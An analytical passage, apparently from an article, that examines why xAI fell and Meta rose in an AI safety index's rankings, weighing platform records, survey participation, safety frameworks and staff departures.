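Between the winter and summer editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Their platform records cannot by themselves explain these changes, because each record ended with the company's first public chatbot, in August 2022 for Meta and November 2023 for xAI. Meta had a very poor platform reputation throughout, yet its grade rose from F in 2024 to D in summer 2025, according to Asianet Newsable, and to D+ in 2026. xAI's grade rose from D- in 2024 to D in summer 2025, then fell to F in 2026.

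The ranks make the movement look somewhat larger than it was. In winter only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth, so a single reviewer could have reversed them. xAI then lost 0.52 points and Meta gained 0.22, both larger than that gap. But DeepSeek, which had no platform record, lost 0.55. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

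January's images don't seem to explain xAI's fall, because xAI already had an F in Current Harms in December 2025, and the letter grades that dropped were in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. The fall may partly reflect missing paperwork, since xAI failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. Meta returned the survey and published a fuller safety framework. Reviewers also noticed a change in Meta's attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle.

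The platform explanation could still hold if a bad record takes time to show its effects and xAI's grade was moving toward X's. But it would have to explain why Meta's grade moved the other way. Musk's aims also don't easily explain the change in xAI's grade, since he wanted a less restricted chatbot in both editions.

Staff changes can at least explain why a company's scores change. xAI lost several senior safety staff over the winter. But *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers also publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, and those companies' scores barely moved. A few departures probably do more damage at a company with a tiny safety team.
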